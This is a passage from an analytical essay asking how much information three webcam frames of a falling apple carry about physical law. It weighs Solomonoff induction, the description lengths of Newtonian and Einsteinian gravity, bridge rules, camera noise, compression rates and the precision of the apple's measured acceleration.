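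Gravity added only about 10 bits to the total that Nielsen and his co-authors calculated. Eight were for the puzzling smallness of the cosmological constant, which sets the curvature of empty space, and about two were for the structure of the theory. Newton's constant added none, because they had used it to define their units. Better measurements and new constants have since added bits. *The Anthropic Principle Is Testable And Appears Weak* (2022) counts two constants in general relativity and 25 in the Standard Model, where Nielsen's group had counted about 19.

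Nielsen and colleagues acknowledged that to explain particle physics to an alien, one would first have to teach it general physics and the ideas needed to define this kind of theory. That would take a huge amount of information, which they left out. The reasoner at the webcam lacks the same background, so Hutter's estimate is the relevant one here. The 10-bit figure for gravity applies to somebody who already knows the rest of physics.

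Nobody can settle how many bits the laws of physics take by finding the shortest program that states them. *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) explains why. Suppose a program of length ℓ could compute the description length of any number, meaning the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A slightly longer program could then try the numbers in order and output the first whose description length exceeds ℓ plus a billion. This is a contradiction, because that program describes the number and is far shorter than ℓ plus a billion. A working simulation gives an upper bound on the length of the laws, but useful lower bounds are almost impossible to prove.

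So the second premise is fairly plausible if "short" means short compared with a video file. Sixteen thousand bits is two kilobytes, and one uncompressed webcam frame is hundreds of times larger.

### Is general relativity longer than Newtonian gravity?

When comparing Newton's theory with Einstein's, the difference in the number of bits each takes to state matters more than the total, because whatever the two theories share cancels out. Byrnes and titotal argued about this difference under titotal's post, and their exchange is the most useful discussion of it in the debate over the apple example.

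Byrnes objected that titotal had treated Newtonian gravity as the default, to be replaced by Einstein's theory only on evidence such as Mercury's orbit. He doubted that Newton's theory takes fewer bits to state from first principles. titotal found this very hard to believe, because Newton's law has far fewer symbols, is far easier to compute and does not require spacetime to curve. titotal added that anyone simulating an apple in a room would find Newton's law shorter to program than Einstein's, but would in practice use neither, because a constant downward force gives the same picture.

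Byrnes answered that this confuses two priors. A length prior penalises a program only for being long, while a speed prior also penalises it for running slowly. When he simulates a falling object, he rounds its position to a limited number of digits, but he doesn't conclude that positions in nature are rounded. He also distinguished a law from the code that solves it. Physicists consider the theory of the strong nuclear force elegant because its equation is simple, even though nobody knows how to solve it numerically in every case.

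He is right about speed, since Solomonoff induction ignores running time. The distinction between a law and its solution helps him less, because the hypotheses in Solomonoff induction are programs that print data, so an equation doesn't count as one until someone has turned it into predictions. Richard Feynman used to make a similar point by joking that all of physics fits into the equation U = 0, if U is defined as the sum of the squared errors of every known law. The definition of U then contains all the physics. But the program that solves the equation can be short if it is allowed to be extremely slow. It could try every possible history on a fine grid, one after another, and print the first that satisfies the equation and the starting conditions. Almost the same search would work for Newton's theory, so most of the solver's length cancels out when the two theories are compared.

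What remains is the length of the two laws. Newtonian gravity, written for a spread-out mass, is

∇²φ = 4πGρ, a = −∇φ

The density of matter ρ determines a single number φ at each point, and objects accelerate down its slope. Einstein's equation looks even shorter. In units that set Newton's constant and the speed of light to 1, and leaving out the cosmological constant, it is

G = 8πT

Here T is a four-by-four table describing matter and energy at a point, and G is now a table describing curvature, not Newton's constant. A program has to build G in stages, starting from the metric, a table of ten independent numbers at each point that gives the distances and times between neighbouring points. It uses the rates at which these numbers change to compute 40 more, which describe how straight lines bend in the chosen coordinates. It then uses those 40 numbers and their rates of change to compute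 the curvature, which has 20 independent components, and adds some of these together to get the ten independent entries of G.

titotal objected that the compact equation "gets ugly fast" when one expands it. On paper it does, to pages of terms, but a program never has to write them out. Each stage is one formula inside a few nested loops. A fair guess is that the whole chain takes a few dozen lines where Newton's takes a handful, which would make Einstein's theory longer by some hundreds of bits.

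Byrnes suspected titotal of "implicitly stacking the deck" by assuming that flat space takes no bits to specify while curved space has to be spelled out. Flat space does take some bits, because a program for Newton's theory has to include Pythagoras's rule for distances in three dimensions and a clock that every point shares. But this is a small fixed table, while Einstein's theory needs a table that varies from point to point and a law for how it varies. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* explains why some of the bits that this freedom seems to add should not count. If a program must make an arbitrary choice among 256 coordinate systems, it needs 8 extra bits to record the choice. But there are then 256 equally good programs, and an ideal reasoner adds up their weights, which exactly cancels the 8 bits.

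The ranking could also flip, since Einstein's theory may well be shorter in a language with commands for curved geometry. In the 1920s the French mathematician Élie Cartan rewrote Newtonian gravity as a theory of curved spacetime. His version needs separate structures for time and space and a rule for free fall that neither of them determines, whereas in Einstein's theory the metric determines all three. When Erich Kretschmann objected in 1917 that any theory can be rewritten to hold in all coordinate systems, Einstein replied with a similar argument, that physicists should prefer the theories that are simple once they are written that way.

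*A Bayesian Foundation for Physical Theories* (2010) notes that symmetry shortens a description, but also that more fundamental theories generally require subtler mathematics. *Occam's Razor as a Formal Basis for a Physical Theory* shows how much a derivation based on simplicity can depend on the choice of language. It derives Newton's second law from a demand for simplicity, but it uses a reference computer that was built to respect the symmetries of Newtonian physics and that the paper itself calls rather artificial.

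A much better argument for Einstein's theory is that Newton's needs corrections. *Compression is Comprehension, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Digital Computation* (2019) argues that general relativity may look longer, but someone using Newton's theory has to keep adding adjustments to match the same phenomena. Hutter turned this into a rule that measures a theory by its own length plus the length of a table listing every observed bit it gets wrong. With centuries of planetary positions, Newton's table grows until Einstein's theory is shorter overall. With three frames of an apple, both tables are the same length, so the argument doesn't favor Einstein's theory.

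titotal and Byrnes ended up close to agreement. titotal conceded that general relativity could count as simpler than Newton's theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew in 1915, including electromagnetism and special relativity. Byrnes agreed that general relativity is much more natural for someone who already has strong evidence for special relativity. On the narrower question of three frames of video, titotal has the better case. Newton's theory is probably shorter in a plain language with no built-in geometry, and even a 100-bit difference would make Einstein's theory hopelessly unlikely by comparison.

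### The evidence needed to single out a theory

Yudkowsky connected the length of a theory to evidence in *Einstein's Arrogance*, a 2007 essay published about eight months before the apple passage. In 1919 a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the eclipse observations contradicted general relativity, and Einstein said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defended him with arithmetic. Picking one hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A test that wrong hypotheses pass only one time in a million provides about 20 bits, so it would still leave a hundred candidates.

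Yudkowsky argued that Einstein must therefore have had a great deal of evidence when he first wrote the equations down, or he would have written different ones. If, for example, general relativity is a 29.3-bit hypothesis, it would be a strange coincidence if Einstein's reading had given him 29.5 bits, just enough to notice the theory but not enough to trust it. More likely, he had far more evidence than he needed, and his confidence was justified.

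The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, and that Einstein could have been one of the lucky ones. Another commenter thought that for every physicist who bet on the right branch of mathematics, dozens or hundreds had probably bet on another. These are good objections to the inference about Einstein's confidence. If a thousand people each guess with 20 bits of evidence when they need 30, there's a good chance that one of them will be right and look like a genius. But the number of bits needed stays the same, and a single reasoner can't count on luck to supply the missing ones.

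The figure of 29.3 bits was invented for the example, and it makes sense only as the information needed by someone who already knew the physics of 1915. A reasoner starting from nothing would need enough bits to specify the whole theory. If general relativity takes 8,000 bits to state and the reasoner's short list can hold a million hypotheses, or about 20 bits, then the evidence has to eliminate all but one in 2⁷⁹⁸⁰ of the programs of that length. Three frames contain enough bits to do this if the bits are of the right kind. The apple claim is therefore slightly in tension with *Einstein's Arrogance*. In the essay, Einstein could find his theory because he had evidence that bore on it, and the question about the apple is whether the frames contain any such evidence.

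### How far thought alone leads

A sketch quoted in a LessWrong discussion describes how a superintelligence might get from a falling apple to general relativity. It sees that the distance fallen grows as the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. It then notices that these laws involve action at a distance, looks for a more local theory, tries a universal speed limit, and concludes that general relativity might be worth testing.

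One link in this chain is weaker than it looks, because action at a distance comes from Newton's law of gravity, not his laws of motion. The reasoner must already have guessed the law of gravity before it can notice this oddity and look for a better theory. But the later links correspond to real mathematics, and each shows how much follows from a few principles.

Riemann supplied the language in 1854, when he described spaces of any number of dimensions in which a metric gives the distance between neighbouring points and can vary from place to place. A mind with no data could invent this geometry, but it could not learn from the geometry alone whether real space is curved, whether the metric should include time, or whether the metric depends on matter.

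Special relativity is the next step. As *Einstein's Speed* retells it, Einstein began with the idea that nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving. He combined this with Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism, which contain a fixed speed for light. Those equations summarise decades of experiments with magnets and wires, and watching an apple fall can't provide the same evidence. But a surprising amount of the theory can be derived without light, as the physicist Vladimir Ignatowski showed in 1910. Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond published a particularly clean version of the derivation in 1976.

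They assume that space and time are the same everywhere, that no direction in space is special, and that the laws are the same for all observers in uniform motion. The uniformity of space and time makes the conversion between two observers' measurements linear. If the second observer moves at speed v along the x direction, the remaining symmetries leave only

x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − κvx)

where γ and κ might both depend on v. Now convert twice in a row, with speeds v₁ and v₂. The combined conversion must have the same form as each single one, so x in the first equation and t in the second must end up with the same factor in front. Multiplying out gives the condition 1 + κ₁v₁v₂ = 1 + κ₂v₁v₂. So κ has the same value for every speed, and is a constant of nature.

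If κ is zero, velocities simply add, as in Newtonian mechanics. If it is positive, 1/√κ is a speed that all observers agree on, and the equations are Einstein's. Lévy-Leblond ruled out negative values by requiring that causes come before their effects for every observer. Thought alone can therefore reduce the possibilities to one unknown number, but it can't supply the value. For an apple falling at 3 metres per second, κv² is about 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small to distinguish from zero with a webcam. titotal is right that Einstein's conversion is longer than Newton's, but only by a constant and a square root, perhaps a few dozen bits, so a superintelligence would surely consider both.

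Gravity requires more assumptions. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved a theorem that answers the question of what equation a theory of curved spacetime could have. Suppose that spacetime has four dimensions, that the metric alone describes gravity, that the equation contains no rates of change beyond second derivatives, and that it guarantees the local conservation of energy and momentum. Then the only possibility, up to the choice of units, is

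G + Λg = 8πT

where g is the metric and Λ is the cosmological constant. A commenter on *Einstein’s Arrogance* had argued for something close to this, asking what sane modifications anyone could make to G = 8πT. The commenter went slightly too far by insisting that G must vanish where there is no matter. The Λ term violates that condition, and cosmologists now include it because the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

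A video of an apple could supply some of Lovelock's assumptions. A reasoner could infer three dimensions of space from the way a turning apple changes its outline, and a dimension of time from the sequence of frames. The decisive assumption is that the metric alone describes gravity. This is plausible mainly because all bodies fall alike, whatever they are made of, which a video of one apple can't show. Without this assumption, other theories of gravity are possible. Carl Brans and Robert Dicke, for example, published a theory in 1961 in which an additional field helps set the strength of gravity.

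General relativity can also be derived from particle physics. Byrnes had this route in mind when he wrote that general relativity would be the natural hypothesis for a mind that had already thought of quantum field theory. Fields in such a theory have a "spin", which determines how they respond to rotation. A massless field produces a long-range force. If its spin is 1, as in electromagnetism, like charges repel, so gravity needs spin 0 or spin 2. Spin 0 is ruled out because gravity would then not bend light. A spin-2 field has to respond to energy of every kind, including its own. Correcting the equations for the field's own energy produces new energy, which needs another correction, and so on without end. Stanley Deser showed in 1970 that the corrections can be summed in a single step, and that the result is general relativity.

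The derivations of gravity's structure start from special relativity and a massless field, and the argument for spin 2 relies on the bending of light, which astronomers first measured in 1919. A falling apple shows only that something is pulling it down. Someone who accepts the premises has hardly any choices left, which explains why Nielsen and colleagues needed only a couple of bits for the structure of gravity. An ideal reasoner that tries every short set of premises will find these, but it will also find the premises of all the rival theories, which aren't much longer.

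### Bridge rules: from the laws to the pixels

Even a perfect statement of the laws does not, by itself, predict the pixels of a video. A full hypothesis also needs bridge rules for the place, the objects, the camera and the file format. Hutter represents these rules as a second program. The first program generates a universe, and the second extracts from it what one particular camera records. A theory's complexity is the combined length of the two programs.

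A theory of everything needs a second program to locate the observations in its output, because otherwise a trivial theory would suffice. A few lines of code can print all the whole numbers in binary, one after another, and every possible video appears somewhere in the output. The code is short, but predicting anything with it also requires specifying where in the output to look, which takes as many bits as the video itself.

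Hutter thought that locating an observer in our own universe would take few bits. He assumed that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so numbering them by age would pick out the Sun in about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from seven billion takes another 33. The total is 111 bits, far fewer than the laws require. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* concludes nearly the opposite, that the Earth is much more complex than the laws of physics and that a program that prints only the Earth needs a huge number of extra bits to locate it.

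Much of the disagreement is about random events, which Hutter left out of his count. If quantum randomness affected which stars formed and which creatures evolved, a program has to record those outcomes or specify the branch of reality in which they happened. Either could take far more than 111 bits. Hutter also counted only the bits needed to give the Sun's number on the list. The program still needs a way to recognise a star among the numbers that describe quantum fields, and later to recognise a camera.

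The reasoner can describe just a patch of ground, an apple, a light and a lens, rather than the whole cosmos from the Big Bang onward. Even this description is long. The shape and markings of one apple could take thousands of bits, and a compact program that writes JPEG files runs to hundreds of lines, about as many as some people allow for general relativity.

On a prior based on length, the size of a number hardly matters by itself. titotal argued that Newtonian gravity requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in view, with its centre six or seven orders of magnitude further away, and that Occam's razor counts against such a theory. But Nielsen and colleagues assign log₂|ln(ratio)| bits to a number of unexpected size, which comes to about 6 bits for the mass and 4 for the distance. The unseen planet makes Newton's hypothesis longer mainly because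 the program has to mention it at all, while a constant downward acceleration fits the same frames with no planet.

A commenter on titotal's post drew a more worrying conclusion from bridge rules in a discussion of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose actions. AIXI penalizes a bit of physical law as much as a bit of bridge rule, and the bridge rules are far longer. The commenter therefore guessed that after some frames of a falling apple, AIXI would give most of its probability to laws *more* complicated than Newtonian gravity, with simpler bridge rules.

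Suppose the true laws take 16,000 bits and the bridge rules a million. A rival theory could describe a world made only of a grid of coloured cells, with a rule that moves a red patch down by a growing number of cells at each step. This world is already the picture, so the theory doesn't have to describe a lens, planet or file format. If its laws take 200,000 bits and its bridge rules 100, its full description is more than 800,000 bits shorter than the true one. The reasoner would then be nearly certain of a false physics, despite having made no mistake in its reasoning.

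Another commenter replied that the bridge rules could be small enough to fit the available data. The commenter guessed that describing the scene might take a hundred or a thousand items, each about as complex as Newtonian physics, which could fit into a few megabytes. A few images contain megabytes of data, so a hypothesis made up of general relativity, quantum field theory and a megabyte of bridge rules would be plausible. The commenter was willing to believe that a video of an apple falling in a forest might need to be a gigabyte in size.

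A megabyte is small compared with storing the pixels one by one, so a program based on the true laws could be shorter than one that contains a copy of the video. It would also have to be shorter than the coloured grid program, which doesn't store every pixel either. More varied data would help real physics much more than extra data of the same kind. Suppose real physics and its bridge rules take 8 million bits, stated once, while the grid world needs 100,000 bits of new rules for each new kind of event, such as a splash, a shadow or a bouncing ball. Real physics then becomes the shorter description after about eighty kinds of event, and three frames of one apple show only one.

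## How many bits three frames contain

A basic webcam produces frames 640 pixels wide and 480 high. Each of the 307,200 pixels has a red, a green and a blue sample, each stored as an 8-bit whole number. One frame therefore takes 640 × 480 × 24 = 7,372,800 bits to store, and three take about 22 million. Hutter conjectured that the shortest program for all of known physics might take about 16,000 bits, so the reasoner appears to have far more data than it needs.

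But most of the stored bits have nothing to do with physics. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so an ideal compressor could reproduce the file from far fewer bits. Most of the compressed bits describe camera noise, and most of the others describe details of the scene, such as the marks on the apple and the blades of grass. Only the small remainder is information about the physical law that would still be useful in a different scene. People arguing about the apple have often quoted the file size when they needed the size of that remainder.

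### Entropy and mutual information

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a measure of uncertainty that works equally well for coins, pixels and laws. If a quantity X can take several values, each with its own probability p, its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy of a variable is the average surprise, in bits, on learning its value. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47, and a choice among a million equally likely laws has about 20. No code can compress a variable's values to fewer bits than its entropy on average.

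Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a law L and an image D, it is

I(L; D) = H(L) − H(L|D)

where H(L|D) is the average uncertainty about the law that remains once the reasoner has seen the image. The same number comes out the other way round, as H(D) − H(D|L), the entropy of the image minus the entropy it would still have for someone who knew the law. The remaining uncertainty can't be negative, so the information about the law can exceed neither H(L) nor H(D). If the reasoner is choosing among a million equally likely laws, even a ten-megabyte image can provide no more than 20 bits about them on average. And a single black-or-white pixel can provide no more than 1 bit, however many laws there are to choose from.

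An apple passes the crude test for speeding up 80% of the time if falling apples do speed up and 10% of the time if they don't. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, an apple passes 45% of the time, and the result has 0.99 bits of entropy. For someone who already knew which hypothesis was true, the result would still have 0.60 bits of entropy on average, because of the camera's errors. The difference, about 0.4 bits, is the information the result gives about the law.

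With a scene S as well as a law, the entropy of an image divides exactly into three parts:

H(D) = I(L; D) + I(S; D|L) + H(D|L, S)

The terms on the right are the information about the law, the information about the scene once the law is known, and the noise, which would be unpredictable even to someone who knew the law and the scene. The scene, S, has to include the camera and the file format as well as the apple, so most of what the bridge rules describe belongs to it.

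### Bits that describe only noise

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a pixel varies randomly. The *Fpack and Funpack User's Guide* (2011), a manual for compressing telescope images, explains that this variation grows as the square root of the number detected. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average is typically off by about 100, and the electronics add more error.

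Suppose the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation (σ) of one brightness level, which is fairly good for a webcam. If the true brightness is exactly 120, the camera records 120 about 38% of the time, 119 and 121 about 24% each, and 118 and 122 about 6% each. The entropy of that distribution is 2.1 bits. A frame has 921,600 samples, so it contains about 1.9 million bits of noise, and three frames contain 5.8 million. At higher noise levels, the entropy is close to log₂ σ + 2.05 bits per sample, so doubling σ adds about one bit per sample.

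No program can compress these bits. *Lossless Astronomical Image Compression and the Effects of Noise* (Pence, Seaman and White, 2009) compressed a large sample of telescope images and found that the noise level almost completely determined the file size. Stars and faint galaxies made hardly any difference in most of the images, because they cover so little of the sky. Astronomers take these images to study the stars and galaxies, so the size of a compressed file is a very poor guide to how much anyone can learn from it.

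*On the Influence of Clipping in Lossless Predictive and Wavelet Coding* (Schnurrer, Seiler and colleagues, 2023) found that noisier images take more bits to compress losslessly, as long as the samples don't clip, meaning hit the end of the brightness scale. In an overexposed sky where every sample is 255, clipping has removed both the noise and any detail in the clouds, so the patch takes almost no bits.

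The figure of 1.9 million assumes that every sample has its own independent error. Most colour sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, and the other two are filled in from neighbouring pixels, which could cut the noise to about a third of that figure. Many webcams also smooth the picture before sending it, which makes the compressed file smaller but can't add information about the garden and usually removes some.

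Yudkowsky mentioned no random errors in the grids of *That Alien Message*, so his physicists never have to separate a small effect from noise.

### What compression leaves

A lossless compressor predicts each sample from those it has already processed and uses −log₂ p bits for a value it gave probability p, so better predictions make smaller files. Researchers often compare compressors on a standard set of 24 Kodak photographs. *NeuralLVC* (Uricchio and Bertini, 2026) reports that the common PNG format needs 4.35 bits for each 8-bit sample. *FMT* (Ali, 2026) reports 2.89 bits for JPEG XL, the strongest conventional format in the comparison, and 2.59 for a large neural network tuned to each photograph. The best published result it lists is 2.52. At these rates, one webcam frame would take 2.3 to 4 million bits.

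A measured file size is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, because a better program might find a pattern that all current ones miss. On another set of photographs, a system built on a large language model made files 10% smaller than Ali's largest network did, but took two to eight minutes per picture.

If a webcam frame compresses to 2.6 bits per sample and 2.1 of those bits are noise, about half a bit per sample is left for the scene and physical law together, or roughly 450,000 bits for the frame. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because the compression rate comes from photographs that may be more or less noisy than webcam frames.

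Lossy compression, which discards detail, needs far fewer bits. *High Visual-Fidelity Learned Video Compression* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) shows an example frame reconstructed from 0.031 bits a pixel, half of what a standard format used. At that rate, a webcam frame would take about 9,500 bits. Uricchio and Bertini cite a system that generates video from about 0.003 bits a pixel, or about 900 bits for a webcam frame.

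These numbers understate the information in the scene. Such systems replace the real grass with plausible grass, and they rely on other frames and on what their networks learned from huge numbers of other videos. Few viewers would notice if the angle of one blade of grass were wrong, but an ideal reasoner might be able to use the real angle.

### Why the second and third frames add less

By the second frame, the reasoner has already seen the lawn, the sky and most of the apple. Uricchio and Bertini measured how much this kind of overlap helps compression on nine standard video clips. The common video format H.265 reduced the clips to 55% of their stored size when it compressed every frame by itself, and to 36% when it could also use other frames. For *akiyo*, a clip of a newsreader who hardly moves, the figure fell from 40% to 12%. For *hall monitor*, which comes from a fixed camera in a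 corridor, it fell only from 50% to 42%, probably because every frame has fresh noise.

Their own neural network, which predicts each frame from the one before, compressed *akiyo* to under 10% of its original size. That is less than 0.8 bits a sample, so the noise in that clip must be well below one brightness level. If the apple video were shot with a camera like that, its noise would be far less than 5.8 million bits.

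Suppose the apple in the garden is 60 pixels across and has fallen 20 pixels since the previous frame. It uncovers about 1,200 pixels of background, which at half a bit a sample adds some 1,800 bits of new scenery. Specifying its new position in the frame to a tenth of a pixel takes only log₂(6,400 × 4,800), or about 25 bits, and the reasoner could have predicted part of that from the earlier frames. Yet the apple claim depends mainly on these few bits, because they record how the apple falls.

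Each new frame also measures again the parts of the scene that stayed still. Averaging two noisy readings gives a more exact brightness, but the second reading adds at most half a bit per sample, and a third adds at most 0.3 bits. Together, the second and third frames plausibly add 100,000 to 450,000 bits, depending on how the detail is spread over the picture. Nearly all of those bits describe finer shades of the same lawn.

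A rough budget for the three frames, with noise of one brightness level, is then:

| Quantity | Bits in three frames |
|---|---|
| Stored | 22.1 million |
| Left after good compression | 6.4 to 6.7 million |
| Noise | 5.8 million |
| Information about the scene | 0.6 to 0.9 million |
| Information about the law | at most about 16,000 |

The last row is an upper limit on what a reasoner could learn about the laws. If Hutter's conjecture is right, that limit is roughly 16,000 bits, whatever the reasoner watches, and it may learn far fewer from watching an apple.

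### Scene or law?

titotal illustrated the difference between data and useful information with a camera in a pitch-black room with its lens cap on. A 400-megapixel camera would provide hardly more information there than a Game Boy camera, a toy from 1998. In 24-bit colour the large camera's file takes 9.6 billion bits, and the toy's takes about 29,000, but neither camera records anything except its own noise.

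titotal also argued that returns diminish fast. The step from no images to one is enormous, and the next two allow the reasoner to notice objects, motion and acceleration. But titotal asked what frame 21 adds to the first 20, or frame 2,001 to the first 2,000.

In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby calculated how much information a stream of data contains about the process that generates it. The stream's total entropy grows in proportion to its length, but if the process has K unknown constants, the information about them grows only as (K/2) log₂ N, where N is the number of observations. Most of what an observer collects over a long time is therefore useless for prediction.

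If every frame measures some constant equally well, frame 21 adds ½ log₂(21/20), or about 0.035 bits, of information about it, and frame 2,001 adds about 0.0004 bits. Acceleration gets easier to measure as the fall gets longer, but frame 21 would still add less than 0.2 bits. Each frame also contains 1.9 million bits of new noise. titotal is therefore right that more frames of the same fall would add little. But the formula applies to unknown constants in a known kind of process, and a frame in which something new happens, such as the apple hitting the ground, could add far more information than another frame of falling.

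One of titotal's readers replied that most pictures of a falling apple include a lot of background detail. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, someone else had argued that an ordinary camera image contains a surprisingly large amount of easily decoded information about the world.

A daylight photograph is very different from one taken with the lens cap on. Random pixels don't compress, so a reasoner that can compress three frames from 22 million bits to under 7 million has more than 15 million bits of evidence that the pixels aren't random, minus the length of the program it uses to compress them. That program has to encode regularities that hold in many scenes, such as neighbouring points usually having similar colours and objects having edges.

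In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of this general structure different kinds of data contain. They looked for the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed computing budget. They counted the information in the model as structure, which they call epiplexity, and everything the model could not predict as random. They trained networks on web text, chess games and CIFAR-5M, a collection of millions of small pictures. The pictures had the most total information but the least structure, and over 99% of their information was random, such as exact pixel values. In a separate estimate for much larger datasets, video had even less structure than still images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat each other.

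The 99% figure doesn't apply directly to three frames. A learner picks up much of the structure early, so the random share is probably smaller in a small sample. The share also depends on how much computation is available. Finzi and colleagues accept that a much simpler program, such as a direct simulation of basic physics, might account for the same data, but they expect it to need more computation than any physical observer could perform. An ideal reasoner would have no such limit. Still, the structure their networks found in pictures is knowledge of what pictures look like, which is very different from knowledge of a law of motion.

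Cosmologists have measured information about physics more directly. They compare the probabilities of different values for a theory's unknown constants before and after an experiment. A gain of 10 bits means that the range of plausible values has shrunk roughly a thousandfold. *Information Gains from Cosmic Microwave Background Experiments* (Seehars, Amara and colleagues, 2014) reports gains of between about 1 and 30 bits for a series of experiments on the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Some of these gains came mostly from shifts in the estimated values rather than better precision. *Information Gains from Cosmological Probes* (Grandis, 2015) reports that the Planck satellite, which mapped this radiation over the whole sky, added 10 bits to what its predecessor had found. It puts the gain from observations of exploding stars at 3.1 bits.

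The same data provide even less information about some questions. Martin, Ringeval and Vennin (2016), in *Information gain on reheating*, studied the period just after inflation, the extremely rapid expansion that many cosmologists think took place at the start of the universe. Planck and a second experiment together provided only 0.82 bits about this period, averaged over nearly 200 models of inflation.

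These experiments refined theories that earlier observations had already narrowed down. A reasoner starting from nothing would learn much more from its first look at almost anything, so the numbers don't estimate how much it would learn from the frames of the apple. But they are a good reason not to judge how much information a dataset contains about a law by the dataset's size.

### Megabytes against a kilobyte

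The commenter who guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte of Python also wrote that a few images can supply a couple of megabytes, which would be more than an ideal reasoner needs.

The comparison does answer one possible objection, that three frames hold too few bits to single out a law that takes 8,000 bits to state. They hold far more than 8,000 bits, but those bits don't necessarily contain the information needed to identify the law. The commenter also proposed estimating how much incompressible data a video of a falling apple contains. That would measure the wrong thing, because noise is the least compressible data, so a noisier camera would seem to reveal more about physics.

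Bits count as evidence between two laws only where the laws predict different pixels. Suppose that the laws predict values for one sample that differ by δ brightness levels, and that the noise has a standard deviation of σ. On average, the sample then provides

δ² / (2σ² ln 2) ≈ 0.72 (δ/σ)²

bits of evidence in favour of the true law. With noise of one level, a difference of one level in just 100 samples adds up to 72 bits, which is enough to overcome prior odds of about 10²¹ to 1. A difference of a thousandth of a level in every sample of all three frames adds up to only 2 bits. If the difference is a billionth of a level, the three frames provide about two trillionths of a bit. Collecting a single bit would then take some 1,600 years of video at 30 frames a second, even if every frame were as informative as these.

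So the same three frames can provide millions of bits of evidence against the hypothesis that the pixels are random, and a great deal against a physics in which objects vanish from one frame to the next. But they provide almost no evidence for choosing between two theories that agree about how apples fall. The frames would support general relativity over the first two hypotheses, but they would also support every other theory that predicts the same video.

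Even a visible difference between two laws' predictions may be weaker evidence than it appears. The reasoner doesn't know the scene in advance, so it can often reconcile a false law with the frames by assuming a slightly larger apple or a more distant camera. To compare two laws properly, the reasoner has to average each law's predictions over all the scenes it considers possible, which may remove much of the apparent disagreement between the laws.

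## What the fall shows and what noise hides

Three frames are the fewest from which anyone can calculate an acceleration. Suppose a webcam takes 30 frames a second and stands close enough to the apple that each pixel covers one millimetre of its path. Counting rows down from the top of the picture, the apple's centre is at 100.0 in the first frame, 120.0 in the second and 150.9 in the third. It moved 20.0 pixels and then 30.9, and the second difference, the amount by which the second step exceeds the first, is 10.9 pixels. The acceleration is

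a = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / Δt²

where Δt is the time between frames. Dividing 10.9 millimetres by the square of a thirtieth of a second gives 9.8 metres per second squared.

An advantage of this formula is that the apple's starting speed cancels out. *The falling chain of Hopkins, Tait, Steele and Cayley* describes experimenters dropping steel nuts, held between two fingers, in front of a 30-frame-per-second camcorder. They calculated too large an acceleration from the total time of fall, so they measured the positions frame by frame and corrected for the speed the nuts already had at the start.

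Suppose each position has an independent random error of 0.1 pixels. The middle position counts twice, so the error in the second difference is 0.1 × √(1² + 2² + 1²), or 0.245 pixels. The error in the acceleration is then 0.22 m/s², about 2% of g. By the formula Nielsen and colleagues used for the constants of nature, a value known this precisely contains log₂(9.8/0.22), or 5 to 6 bits.

The same three positions are much stronger evidence on the simpler question of whether the apple speeds up at all. The second difference of 10.9 pixels is 44 times its error, or about 1,400 bits of evidence against a steady speed. That figure overstates the evidence, because other explanations are far more likely than a 44-fold error. For instance, if the camera had dropped a frame between the second and third, an apple moving at a steady speed would have appeared to move twice as far in that interval. Even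 so, the reasoner could be very confident that the apple accelerates.

From three frames, a superintelligence could not tell whether the acceleration is constant. Constant acceleration makes position a quadratic function of time, y = A + Bt + Ct², whose three adjustable numbers can be chosen to fit any three positions exactly, including those of an apple whose acceleration is doubling. A fourth frame allows the first test, because the third difference, y₄ − 3y₃ + 3y₂ − y₁, should be zero if the acceleration is constant. The error in this difference is 0.45 pixels, so four frames could rule out a change in acceleration of more than about 4% of g per frame. The fourth grid in Yudkowsky's story serves the same purpose.

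An ideal reasoner could locate the apple much more precisely than to a tenth of a pixel, because hundreds of pixels along its outline change together when it moves. If the apple differs from the background by 100 brightness levels and the noise is one level, a rough calculation gives an error of about 0.003 pixels, even with some motion blur. The extra precision would add about five bits of information about the acceleration. At that precision, the effect of air matters, since buoyancy alone reduces the acceleration of a small apple by about 0.01 m/s², which is more than the error in the measured acceleration.

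### Pixels per frame squared

The calculation assumed that each pixel covers a millimetre and that the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, but nobody has told the reasoner either value. The reasoner measures an acceleration of 10.9 pixels per frame squared. To convert that into metres per second squared, it must multiply by the length each pixel covers and by the square of the frame rate.

Without those numbers, very different scenes give the same three pictures. Objects on the Moon fall at 1.62 m/s², so an apple dropped there and filmed at about 12 frames a second would also show a second difference of 10.9 pixels. An apple one centimetre across, dropped on the Moon and filmed from closer up at 30 frames a second, would show the same difference. Film-makers use this relation when they film a collapsing model building at high speed and play it back slowly to make it look full-sized.

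The apple can serve as a ruler. It is 60 pixels across, so it accelerates by 0.18 apple diameters per frame squared. This replaces pixels as the unit of length, but a reasoner that has never seen an apple doesn't know how large one is, and the frame is still the only unit of time. To get further, it would need a second process of known duration in the picture, and even then it would only know the ratio between the two.

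Most of the 5 or 6 bits are information about the scene. Even in proper units, g is mostly a fact about the Earth and only indirectly about the laws of physics, as the Moon's lower value shows. In pixels and frames, the number also depends on the distance to the camera and on its settings. The frames reveal little more about the law than that unsupported objects here accelerate downwards.

The missing scale matters even more for relativity. The speed of light in this video is about 10¹⁰ pixels per frame. A reasoner that had guessed special relativity would not know that number, so it could not work out how large the effects should be.

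### What real videos achieve

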